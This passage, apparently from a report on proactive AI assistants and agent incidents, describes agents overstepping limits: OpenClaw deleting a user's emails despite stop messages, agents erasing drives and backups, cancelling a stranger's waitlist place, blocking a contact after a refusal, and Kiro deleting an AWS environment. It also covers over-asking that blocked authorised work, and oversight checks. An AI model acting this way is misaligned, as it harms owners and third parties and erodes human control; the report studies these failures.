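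The software therefore handled her messages as ordinary conversation. According to OpenClaw's July documentation, *Command queue*, such messages by default reach the model only after it finishes its current round of tool calls, and they do not abort a running tool. In some other modes, they wait until the whole run is over. The default may have been different in February. If one long command was doing the deleting, the model may not have received "Do not do that" until the command had finished. Or the model may have received the messages and carried on, since the screenshot shows it issuing further commands as she wrote.

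The developers extended the list almost immediately. According to the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026), they added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and stop words in several other languages, and allowed for exclamation marks. The notes do not mention Yue, but the match with her messages is unlikely to be a coincidence. All three of her messages are on the current list.

A message such as "no, leave my email alone" still goes only to the model. The developers had good reason to keep the requirement that a stop phrase be the whole message. If any message containing "stop" ended the run, an owner could not ask the agent to add a stop in Leeds to a travel plan. A button avoids this problem because the software doesn't have to interpret a click.

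Ending the run may not be enough either. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, processes that the agent has started in the background need a separate kill command, which the owner is supposed to ask the agent to issue. The owner therefore depends on the model's cooperation when there is least reason to count on it. Killing the processes on the Mac did not depend on the model, but Yue could not have done it if she had been away from the computer.

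### Whether the emails were gone

Yue could probably have recovered all the emails unless the agent also emptied the Trash, though sorting them would have been tedious. Wang and colleagues describe the emails as irreversibly deleted, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions data loss. But the agent's commands refer to trashing emails, and The Daily Star reports that it later said it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of them. Archiving a Gmail message only removes it from the inbox. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* explains that deleted messages stay in the Trash for 30 days, during which the user can restore them. In accounts run by an organisation, an administrator has another 25 days to do so.

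The inbox's owner had the advantage of watching the deletions happen. Suppose an ambient assistant wrongly trashes one email a day and its owner notices after 90 days. About 60 of those emails will have passed the 30-day limit for restoring them, though the owner could have recovered each one by noticing in time.

### What an action has to leave intact

Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an action can be reversed depends on what it left intact. An undo button can't restore something that no longer exists. Three of their other incidents show how much this varies, although all three began with a command from the user and so are little help in deciding when an assistant should act unprompted.

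In the first incident, a man asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with files on a computer, to tidy his wife's desktop. He could not see which files it was removing, and a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs disappeared. If the family had a backup, they lost only the time it took to restore the photographs, but Wang and colleagues do not record whether one existed.

In the second case, Google's programming agent Antigravity was supposed to clear the cache, or temporary files, of a single project. Instead, it ran a command that erased an entire drive partition. The command bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. The agent chose both the wrong target and the wrong method, since even a single folder deleted by mistake with this command would have bypassed the bin.

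Backups help only if the agent cannot reach them. Wang and colleagues also describe a programming agent that deleted the main database of the company PocketOS and all the backups stored on the same system in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it.

In the third case, an Australian man named Andrew was using OpenClaw to book gym classes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Andrew was fourth on a waitlist and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that it had cancelled the first person's place on the waitlist as a test, which had moved him up to third. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the cancellation came before his question, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it came in response to his request. The order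 affects how much Andrew is to blame, but not whether the agent could undo the cancellation.

Andrew told the agent to put the person back, but it could not. The gym's software checked a user's identity before creating a booking or adding somebody to a waitlist, but not before cancelling. The agent could therefore remove other people but not add them, which it discovered only after the cancellation. According to Cyber Daily, it told Andrew that the person would have to rejoin at the back of the waitlist, and said it would use a dry run in future, meaning a test that makes no changes.

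Neither the agent nor Andrew could reverse the cancellation, but the gym or its software supplier could presumably have restored the place from their records before the class began. Andrew had the agent report the flaw to the supplier, but nobody appears to have told the person who lost the place, who had the most reason to complain.

An owner can't take back information that an assistant has disclosed. The buyer of the keyboard still knew Robb's address after the sale fell through. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that OpenClaw sent more than 500 messages to Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, and his wife, and spammed other contacts, after he gave it access to his iMessage account. An apology can correct a message, but people will still have read it. Owners can make some disclosed information useless afterwards.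 They can change a revealed password in a minute, but they would have to move house to change a home address.

### Keeping a way back

Deletion is the easiest action to make reversible. The assistant gets a tool that moves items to a holding folder, which only the owner, or a timer the assistant cannot alter, can empty. The timer should run longer than the owner is likely to take to notice a mistake, which may well be more than 30 days for family photographs. Items in the folder still take up storage. In the earlier example, Ana's assistant deleted videos because her storage was nearly full, so a holding folder would not have helped. She would have had to buy more storage or check the videos herself.

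For a large clean-up, the owner could approve a fixed list. The agent might propose 214 emails, the owner would skim them, and the deletion tool would accept only those 214. This is close to what Yue asked for, except that the tool would enforce it. Asking her about each email would take far too long, and she would probably approve a list of 5,000 as inattentively as any other long prompt.

Messages can wait in an outbox before they go out. Let *s* be the chance that the owner notices an unwanted message while it waits, and *d* the cost of the delay. As before, *p* is the probability that the owner wants the action and *C* the cost of a wrong one. Holding the message is worthwhile when

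(1 − p)sC > d.

Suppose the assistant is 98% sure that a message is wanted, the owner catches half of the unwanted ones, and the delay counts as a loss of 0.02. Holding a message that discloses an address, with C = 10, avoids an average loss of 0.1, so the delay is worth it. For a reply about whether a cable is included, with C = 0.5, holding avoids only 0.005, so it isn't. A single delay for all messages would therefore be either too short for the dangerous ones or a nuisance for the rest.

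The formula also shows when a delay is useless. A ten-minute hold at three in the morning, for example, does almost nothing because *s* is close to zero. Electric Elves had this problem when its agents acted after five minutes without a reply. An important message should wait until its owner has had a realistic chance to see it.

A stop control should work from the owner's phone and should stop the agent's process or cut off its access directly, without going through the conversation. Cutting off the agent's access to Gmail would have prevented further deletions whatever the Mac was doing. OpenClaw has an interrupt mode in which each new message aborts the current run, which would have saved many of Yue's emails. But if an owner added "check the spam folder as well" halfway through a long job, that message would also end the run, perhaps leaving the job half done.

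All of these remedies make the assistant slower or less convenient, and people use assistants to save time. This objection is much weaker if the remedies apply only to the few actions that nobody can undo, because the delay is a matter of minutes and the mistake may be permanent. Somebody still has to decide beforehand which actions those are. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, responded to the gym case by advising more broadly that agents be kept to low-risk tasks and that a person review, approve and monitor what they do. Following that advice strictly would rule out much of what the products are for.

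### The case for informed abstention

The software check that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested is meant to produce what they call informed abstention, in which the agent pauses before a step it lacks grounds to take and says what is missing, without abandoning the task. If an employer writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why. Before making a serious commitment that nobody has approved, it should prepare everything, state exactly what it is about to do and wait for approval.

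Tests that reward guessing are one reason they give for why agents seldom pause like this. Human raters also prefer confident answers during training, and companies then measure how many tasks an agent completes and how few turns it takes. Some tests of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks the user's credit card number.

The obvious remedy is a rule telling the agent to pause. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared such a rule with their check, in which a separate model read the conversation and judged whether the user had approved the action. They used simulated personnel and server-management tasks. These are the results for three of their seven models.

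| Model | Set-up | Hazardous cases blocked | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No rule | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | Written rule | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | Check outside the agent | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No rule | 61.7% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Written rule | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Check outside the agent | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No rule | 80.0% | 45.8% |
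| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written rule | 81.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Check outside the agent | 90.8% | 91.7% |

Under the written rule, GPT-4o completed only 1 of the 24 authorised actions (4.2%), because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the rule without becoming more hesitant, so newer models may cope better with written rules. The difference between 1 and 22 completed actions is too large to be chance, but with so few cases, the smaller differences could be. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining tenth of hazardous cases to agents that declined without calling a tool. Those cases count as failures to block, even though declining does no damage.

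Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour is also a reason not to rely on a model's general caution. Without any rule, it carried out only 7 of the 24 authorised actions in the test, but it also cancelled a stranger's place on a waitlist to see whether it could.

For Yue, the check's most useful feature would have been blocking deletion by default. Her rule was a prohibition, so when compaction removed it, nothing prevented the agent from deleting her emails. With a check that requires approval, the agent asks again if the approval gets lost, which is annoying but harmless. This holds only if the check reads the original messages, because a summary such as "the user wants the inbox cleaned up" could easily pass for permission.

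The main practical difficulty is specifying, for every tool, which details it needs and which actions require approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think a small team could do this for a fixed set of tools but expect trouble with hundreds, and Dots connect to thousands of apps. At the gym, the agent found the unprotected cancellation function by itself, so nobody would have written a policy for it. The check could have prevented the cancellation only by blocking every function that lacked a policy. Under that rule, Andrew's agent could not have booked his class until somebody had reviewed the gym's software.

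## Tests of whether assistants know when to act

A check that blocks unapproved actions would have protected Yue's inbox, but it doesn't help an assistant judge when help would be welcome. Recorded incidents are poor evidence of how well assistants make this judgment, because people don't report an assistant for rightly staying silent and rarely notice when it should have spoken up. In a simulation, researchers can decide beforehand which situations call for help, so they can count missed interventions as well as needless ones.

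### A simulated phone and a refused offer

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates an Android phone with 23 apps and four invented owners: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Each owner has a profile of habits and preferences. GPT-4o plays the owner and can see the profile. The agent cannot see it and has to infer the habits from a log of the owner's phone activity, padded with irrelevant entries such as accidental taps.

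In 64 of the 192 tasks, the agent gets the time and place but no specific request, and it can act, ask first or stay silent. Each situation occurs for all four owners, and the right response can differ between them. For example, one owner may want coffee ordered when they arrive at work, while another has no such habit.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the 11 models, handling 44 of these 64 tasks correctly. Chen and colleagues sorted its 20 failures into four kinds. The examples come from the same tests but not necessarily from this model.

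| Failure | Number of the 20 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted intervention | 12 | The agent opens a shopping app and starts browsing, though nothing called for it. |
| False passivity | 4 | At 8:10 am, it does not look up the weather for the grandmother, who checks it every morning. |
| Navigation error | 3 | It correctly infers that old screenshots are due for deletion, then gets stuck in the gallery app. |
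| Acting after a refusal | 1 | It asks about a text message, gets a no, and blocks the sender. |

In the last example, the developer receives a text reading "Hi, this is Bob, my new number." The agent asks whether to act on it, and the developer says no. The agent then labels Bob as a spammer and blocks his number. Saving the number without asking could have caused less trouble, since the developer would still have received Bob's messages. The developer may not discover the block for weeks, because they could assume that Bob just hasn't written.

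Chen and colleagues think the agent overgeneralised from similar cases involving unknown numbers. In another of their tasks, the correct response is to block and report a suspicious sender. The owner's refusal to save the number may also have misled the agent, since somebody who refuses might not know the sender. But an owner who declines a small change has not approved a larger one. Software outside the model could enforce this by preventing any further change to that contact until the owner asks for one. This would occasionally stop the agent from blocking a real spammer, but the owner could still block them by hand.

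Models differed in the kind of error they made. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, acted in only 31.8% of the cases that called for action. It still handled 40 of the 64 tasks correctly, apparently because most of them called for restraint. That total makes the model look much more useful than it would be to an owner who wanted help.

The test also counts every failure equally, so failing to open a weather page counts as much as blocking a friend. Under the rule for when to act, blocking a friend should count for far more. The test also uses the hidden profile to determine what the owner wants, which is questionable even for the weather. Somebody who checks the forecast every morning may not want the phone to open it for them.

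### How early and how far to help

HALO-Arena, the simulated environment that Pei and colleagues built for their benchmark, also tests how much an assistant does once it decides to help. It has 400 scenarios involving 50 invented people, spread over ten areas of life such as household management, health and travel. Each scenario develops one of four needs:

- a dependency, where something that a future activity requires is missing;
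- a blockage, where an activity has started and cannot continue;
- a risk, where harm is possible but has not happened yet;
- an opportunity, where the person could gain something but loses nothing by ignoring it.

Pei and colleagues tested assistants on scenarios of four to six events, such as an email followed by a calendar change, stopping at various points to let the assistant respond. At some points help would be premature, and at others it would come too late. The assistant could search the person's files and databases first, and the best response always depended on at least one fact stored there. Twenty annotators then judged 8,000 responses from ten models. They recorded whether the assistant had stayed silent, drawn attention to something, prepared a step or carried it out, and whether that was acceptable.

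| Model | Acceptable responses | Stayed silent | Acted too early | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9% | 30.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 31.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3% | 3.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8% | 3.9% | 27.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8% | 2.5% | 26.3% | 14.8% |

The two best models stayed silent far more often than the other three. Pei and colleagues compared the two Gemini models at 623 points where both had responded. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened more often, which raised acceptable interventions by 5.9 percentage points but lowered acceptable silence by 20.7 percentage points. Staying silent isn't enough, though, since the small model Qwen3.5-9B stayed silent in a fifth of cases and annotators accepted only 41.5% of its responses.

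An assistant can also act at the right moment but do too much or too little. Among well-timed interventions that annotators rejected, about half of the reminders gave too little help, while three-quarters of the completed actions went too far. In one family scenario, a stored note allowed the assistant to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request about Saturday morning, which the note did not allow. The model probably included these details because they would normally make a message more useful.

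Assistants seem to give better reminders when they first look things up in the files or databases. Annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders from assistants that had done so and 40.8% of the rest. Part of the gap exists because better models look things up more often. When Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same point and adjusted for the model, a gap of about nine percentage points remained.

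Only one person judged each response, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would disagree about whether a reminder was welcome. The same person judged all the models on a given scenario, which makes the comparison between models fairer. A more serious limit is that the study treats each response separately. If an assistant sent the same premature reminder after each of five events, judges would assess each reminder but not the nagging as a whole.

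### Live help from video and sound

In HALO-Arena, events wait until the assistant has finished thinking, but an assistant that watches through a camera has to speak while its help is still useful. *Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can do this, using 400 short videos. The assistant should speak at least once in 290 of them and say nothing in the other 110. An AI video generator produced 277 of the videos, so the researchers could include falls and choking without endangering anyone. Some videos form pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether another person has already dealt with the hazard.

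The assistants received a written task before each video, so these tests only partly measure unprompted action. The task specified what to watch for, and the assistant had to decide when to speak and what to say. To get a video fully right, it had to give every required response correctly and within its time window, and say nothing else.

Hong and colleagues tested twelve configurations of models built for live audio and video. The table compares four of them with the average for four people who did the same task.

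| | Required responses correct and on time | Silence kept where required throughout | Videos with required help fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 62.3% | 91.8% | 53.1% |
| MOSS-VL | 5.8% | 82.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.4% | 93.6% | 3.8% |
| JoyAI | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gander | 1.1% | 99.1% | 2.1% |

The best model, MOSS-VL, got 13 of the 290 videos fully right. People got just over half fully right, so the standard is strict, but its strictness explains little of the gap between people and models. JoyAI gave the most correct responses because it talked almost constantly, while Gander hardly spoke.

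The models could often identify the right response when asked, even when they failed to give it unprompted. Gemini 3.8 Live correctly answered 78.3% of multiple-choice questions about what an assistant should say in the same videos. Slowness was not the main problem, since allowing ten extra seconds for each response raised no model's share of correct responses by more than six percentage points.

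Models that spoke at the right time could still be wrong. JoyAI said there were twelve cups of coffee when there were three, because it kept adding to its count. In a video of a man who had fallen in a bathroom, MiniCPM-o 4.5 recognised the fall in time but advised cleaning up the water and helping him up immediately. The correct advice was to avoid moving hastily and to call for emergency help. This error is more serious than the miscount because lifting an injured person could make the injury worse.

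Hong and colleagues also tried reminding the models of their task. Repeating the task every five seconds raised Gemini's correct responses from 3.4% to 20.5%, but it also raised unwanted remarks from 0.57 to 5.16 for each minute the model should have been silent. The reminders seem to have made the model speak more without making it much better at choosing when to speak.

These results are mostly relevant to smart glasses and similar devices, and have little relevance to assistants that work through email and calendars, which can use slower and stronger models. An automatic judge compared the wording of each response with a reference answer without seeing the video, so it may have rejected some useful remarks that the researchers had not anticipated.

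### How suggesting every time earns a high score

JoyAI and Gander would be hard to compare using a single number, but many studies report one anyway. It is often the F1 score, which can be high even for an assistant that never stops talking. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a test based on the phone records of 82 people. The test describes 315 moments by user, time and setting, such as being at home or commuting. A suggestion was warranted in 215 of them and unwarranted in the other 100.

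Precision is the share of an assistant's suggestions that were warranted. Recall is the share of warranted suggestions that it actually made. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An assistant that makes a suggestion every time catches all 215 warranted moments, so its recall is 100%. Its precision is 215/315, or 68.3%. Together, these give an F1 score of 81.1%. But the assistant also makes a suggestion in all 100 moments when it should stay silent, so its false-alarm rate is 100%.

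F1 doesn't show this because its formula leaves out correct silences. False alarms lower precision, but when most moments call for a suggestion, precision is high whatever the assistant does. If a share *q* of moments calls for help, suggesting every time gives an F1 of 2q/(1 + q). With one such moment in 48, that would be only 4%. An F1 of 81% may therefore be worthless or excellent, depending on how many of the test's moments call for help.

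Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of moments warranting no suggestion in which the assistant stays silent. An assistant that always makes a suggestion or never makes one scores 50%, regardless of how many moments warrant a suggestion. An assistant can exceed 50% only if it makes suggestions more often when they are warranted than when they aren't.

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods using the same history and the same models. These are the results with Qwen3-VL-8B.

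| Method | Warranted suggestions made (of 215) | False alarms (of 100) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest every time | 215 | 100 | 81.1% | 50.0% |
| Simple retrieval | 206 | 98 | 79.4% | 48.9% |
| Written profile of the user | 213 | 96 | 81.3% | 51.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 171 | 36 | 81.0% | 71.8% |

The written profile has the highest F1 score, and the researchers' own method scores slightly lower than suggesting something every time. But their method is the only one of the four that distinguishes the two kinds of moment to any useful extent, as measured by balanced accuracy.

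Simple retrieval gives the model a few related records from the user's past and leaves it to decide whether to act. Related records nearly always exist, so the model nearly always finds something to suggest. But a record of someone often ordering coffee, for example, doesn't show whether they want coffee now.

Zhang and colleagues instead make a past routine qualify before the model sees it. Their software groups similar past tasks together. A group must contain at least twelve occurrences, at least four of them in the present setting. Each occurrence in that setting then receives a weight of

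exp(−d²/2),

where *d* is the difference in hours between its time of day and the present. An occurrence at exactly this time counts as 1, one an hour away as 0.61 and one three hours away as 0.01. If the weights add up to less than 0.25, the routine doesn't qualify, and if none does, the assistant should stay silent. It can therefore offer coffee at home at eight in the morning, but not on the commute home.

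The setting mattered more than the time. In a test of the selection step alone, ignoring the setting raised the false-alarm rate from 37% to 62%, while ignoring the time raised it to 46%. With both requirements in place, the method still raises too many false alarms for an assistant that checks all day. Suppose it checks every half hour and one of the 48 checks calls for a suggestion. With the error rates in the table, it would make about 17 needless suggestions a day and catch the useful one 80% of the time. Using the benefit B and cost C from the rule for when to act, the daily value of its suggestions is

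0.795B − 47 × 0.36C.

The assistant's net benefit is positive only if a useful suggestion is worth more than about 21 times the harm of a needless one. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this, because it gives equal weight to moments that warrant help and moments that don't, regardless of how common each is or how much harm the errors do. It is better than F1 for measuring whether an assistant can tell those moments apart. To decide whether to switch the assistant on, an owner also needs the false-alarm rate and a rough idea of how often help is warranted.

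Zhang and colleagues worked from recordings, so nobody received these suggestions. Some people might have welcomed a suggestion at a moment when the test counts silence as correct, or disliked an accurate guess about their habits.

### What agents check before changing something

Two other tests measure whether an assistant examines its environment before changing anything, which matters just as much when the assistant has chosen the task itself. Both tests begin with a request, so they don't measure whether it knows when to act unprompted.

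Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, wrote 205 requests for a simulated iPhone, each with requirements the user doesn't state. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent must combine the left and right channels, or each listener may miss part of the sound, and centre the volume balance, which is set far to the right. Combining the channels pauses the podcast, so the agent also has to restart it. GPT-5 did all of this, after checking the audio settings without being told to.

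An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every requirement. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, though it met an average of 72.7% of the requirements in each. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on requests that could lead to severe and irreversible harm, passing half of them. For example, "Delete old documents" implies that the agent should keep active projects and files that have no backup.

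Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts in which an agent had met some requirements but missed others it could have discovered. Agents often acted without checking the calendar or which device was playing the sound. They also turned on a main feature without the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. For example, an assistant can silence a phone for a medical appointment and leave it silenced afterward, and nobody may notice until that evening.

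The pass rate doesn't measure how often agents mishandle ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it completely. They discarded every scenario that all the models could handle, which presumably included many everyday requests. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything, although a question such as "Should I turn the sound back on at five?" would often be the best response.

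*SMH-Bench* (2026) describes a stricter check on side effects, run in a simulated home. After a control task, software checks that the devices the user meant are in the right state and that every other device is unchanged. Suppose the user wants the fans on in all humid rooms except the hallway. An agent that switches on every fan in the house gets each intended fan right, just as an assistant that always makes suggestions catches every useful moment. The agent fails only because the software also checks the hallway and the dry rooms.

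The benchmark has 1,100 tasks, including control tasks, questions, and requests that need clarification. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 13 models, succeeding in 85.2% of tasks when it could query the home step by step. It was much weaker at setting up automations, at 64.0%. Every model compared across home sizes did worse in larger homes, which have more devices that an agent can confuse with the right one. Given a summary of the home's state in advance, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95.3% of tasks in small apartments and 83.8% in a home with 135 devices, while Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 73.3% and 46.7%.

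Being able to look things up helped most with vague requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3% of them correctly when it worked from a summary and 91.3% when it could inspect the home. Models tested on SmartBench could not inspect the home.

The success rates don't separate changes to the wrong device from other errors, such as malformed commands, so they don't measure how often an agent disturbed something unrelated. The check also compares only final states, so an agent that unlocked the front door by mistake and locked it again ten seconds later would pass. Checking a log of the agent's actions would catch this mistake.

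### Newer models and real products

The two tests that include the newest models, HALO-Arena and Omni-Life, give mixed results on whether newer models do better. On HALO-Arena, Gemini 3.8 Flash did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, largely because it had learned to stay silent. On Omni-Life, Qwen3.8 Flash got 8 videos fully right and its predecessor Qwen3.5 Flash got 9, which is no meaningful difference. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's earlier test, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% of scenarios, less than half as many as GPT-5. A company that puts a newer model into its assistant would therefore have to run such tests again to know whether the assistant has become better at judging when to act, even if it has become better at nearly everything else.

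Simulations work well for that kind of comparison because each model faces the same situations, including dangerous ones. The mistakes they uncover probably reflect real tendencies. An agent that blocks Bob after a refusal in a simulation could do the same on a real phone if nothing stopped it.

Whether anything would stop such an action depends on the product, but these tests mostly examine models with a simple set of tools. Muse's monitor or an idle Dot's read-only mode might have stopped the assistant from blocking Bob's number. Other features of real products could make matters worse. An assistant that has run for months has stored notes, some of them false, whereas most of these tests start each case from a clean state. Real owners may also stop reading suggestions after a week of needless ones, unlike a simulated owner who answers every question.

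The simulations can't show how often a deployed assistant goes wrong in a week, mainly because, as in SmartBench, far too many of their cases call for help. Every HALO-Arena scenario does, as do almost three-quarters of the Omni-Life videos. This saves researchers work, because if one moment in 48 calls for help, they would have to label about 4,800 moments to find 100 that do.

A company with many users could collect such data from real life by asking volunteers whether they would have wanted help at randomly chosen moments when the assistant stayed silent. If 1,000 volunteers each answered one question a week, and they had wanted help in one of every 48 silent moments, the company would find about 20 missed interventions a week. Volunteers would not report needs they never noticed, such as a slow leak under the dishwasher.

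## What 695 recorded incidents show

Simulations can show how models compare, but not what has gone wrong with agents already in use. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study that sorts 695 recorded incidents into twelve kinds of failure. Its examples include Yue's inbox and the *Wall Street Journal*'s vending agent. The study is much better evidence of the range of failures than of how common each one is.

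### From 3,754 records to 695

The records came from two public repositories, AIAAIC (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505), which collect press reports of harm or controversy involving AI. Wang and colleagues copied both on 17 June 2026 and looked for records involving agents in three ways. They checked more than 400 product names and kept 98, took records that the repositories had tagged "agentic", and searched titles for "agent" and "bot". This produced 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates.

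They then read the linked news reports and excluded 255 records. Of these, 135 did not concern a deployed agent, 52 described no actual failure, and 68 described a failure, such as a dispute over training data, that did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. The remaining 695 records involve many systems that most people would not call agents, such as ChatGPT and Tesla's Autopilot.

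The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records the search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the study. If the rest are similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, and the 695 are roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones in the repositories. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the omissions affect the counts more than the categories.

The repositories are incomplete too. AIAAIC had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both. If the two found incidents independently, this overlap implies about 53 such incidents (20 × 16 / 6), of which they had recorded 30. Both probably record the famous cases, which would make the real total higher.

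### The twelve failure modes

Two of the researchers wrote short descriptions of what broke down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped these descriptions into "failure modes", which the team revised more than sixteen times. The modes fall into three stages: during the interaction, after something has gone wrong, and over time. An incident can have more than one mode, and the average is 1.6.

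The researchers also assigned each incident to one of two levels of autonomy. At low autonomy, a person takes part in every contribution the agent makes. At high autonomy, the agent leads, and the person only delegates, approves or observes. The last column of the table roughly matches the entries to the five failures described earlier.

| Stage and mode | All | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) | Closest of the five failures |
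|---|---|---|---|---|
| During: unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 | Opaque action, in part |
| During: unclear provenance | 224 | 184 | 40 | Opaque action, in part |
| During: limited visibility | 38 | 19 | 19 | Opaque action |
| During: insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 | None |
| During: boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 | Acting beyond instructions |
| When wrong: failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 | Error accumulation |
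| When wrong: no timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 | Irreversible effect, in part |
| When wrong: failed stop or handoff | 42 | 25 | 17 | None |
| When wrong: no effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 | Irreversible effect |
| Over time: behavioural drift | 56 | 43 | 13 | Error accumulation |
| Over time: overextended authority | 44 | 16 | 28 | Acting beyond instructions |
| Over time: unhealthy dependency | 54 | 49 | 5 | None |

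Wang and colleagues' study has no separate mode for premature conclusions. It classifies incidents by what people could see, stop or undo, and news reports rarely reveal what evidence an agent had when it acted. Apple Intelligence once turned alerts about a darts semi-final into a notification that a player had won the championship, before the final had taken place. The study lists this premature conclusion under "no timely intervention" because nobody could stop the notification. The study also has no mode for missed interventions.

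Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents to test their definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if coders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.95 for autonomy and ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the modes. Those are good scores, but the lowest, for drift, leaves some doubt about that mode. Drift is rare, applying to about 8% of incidents, so each coder would have found it in about 11 of the 139, and they would have disagreed about roughly five. Only one researcher coded each of the remaining 556 incidents.

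Raw counts can mislead here because the low-autonomy group is nearly twice as large. Boundary violations make up 38% of incidents in each group, with 170 at low autonomy and 91 at high. From low to high autonomy, the share of incidents classed as "no timely intervention" rises from 1% to 22% and overextended authority from 4% to 12%, while undetected failures fall from 25% to 16% and drift from 9% to 5%.

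The rise in "no timely intervention" comes partly from how the category is defined. A chatbot's wrong answer usually causes no harm until somebody acts on it, so there is nearly always time to intervene. The same failure mode can also cover very different events. In one low-autonomy boundary violation, an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, which has little in common with Muse giving out an address.

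### Why the counts are not failure rates

The expected number of recorded failures of one kind is the product

u × f × r,

where *u* is the number of times people used agents, *f* the chance of that failure per use, and *r* the chance that somebody reports the failure and a repository records it. The study measures only the product. Boundary violations outnumber drift by 261 to 56, but suppose one boundary violation in 1,000 reaches the repositories and only one case of drift in 10,000. Drift would then be about twice as common. Its chance of being recorded probably is lower, since an agent that slowly becomes less useful gives a journalist no event to write about.

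Wang and colleagues make no claim about how often failures happen. They expect the repositories to overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and to miss failures that companies catch internally. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, with most high-autonomy cases in the later years, so comparing the two autonomy levels is partly a comparison of old systems with new ones.

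The total depends heavily on where researchers look, as another search shows. Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026) describes how Tommy Shaffer Shane and two colleagues filtered 3.39 million posts on X. They found 698 incidents from a six-month period, all involving AI systems that deceived users, ignored instructions or got around safeguards.

### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

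Wang and colleagues' main example of overextended authority is Kiro, Amazon's programming agent. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had Kiro fix a bug using the engineer's elevated access. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage. Two people normally had to approve such changes. Wang and colleagues argue that Kiro inherited the engineer's place in this process along with the access, so the engineer's standing satisfied a check meant to involve a second person, even though the engineer was no longer making the decision.

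Amazon blamed the outage on a user's misconfigured access controls and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused it. The company says the outage affected one service, used by customers to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. AWS told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a senior AWS employee who called this outage and a second one "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

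The two sides are closer on the main point than they sound, since both describe an agent using more access than the job needed. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But a company that gives an engineer broad access also relies on the engineer's judgement about when to use it, and Kiro may have lacked that judgement.

It is less clear that Kiro got past a working check. According to the Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, though they normally would have. Amazon made peer review for production access mandatory only afterwards, so the two-person rule may have been a custom that no software enforced.

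Incident records don't always preserve such disagreements. The AI Incident Database lists Amazon's reply alongside the press reports. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) mentions Amazon's explanation but states as fact that Kiro made unauthorised changes. The engineer's role apparently permitted those changes.

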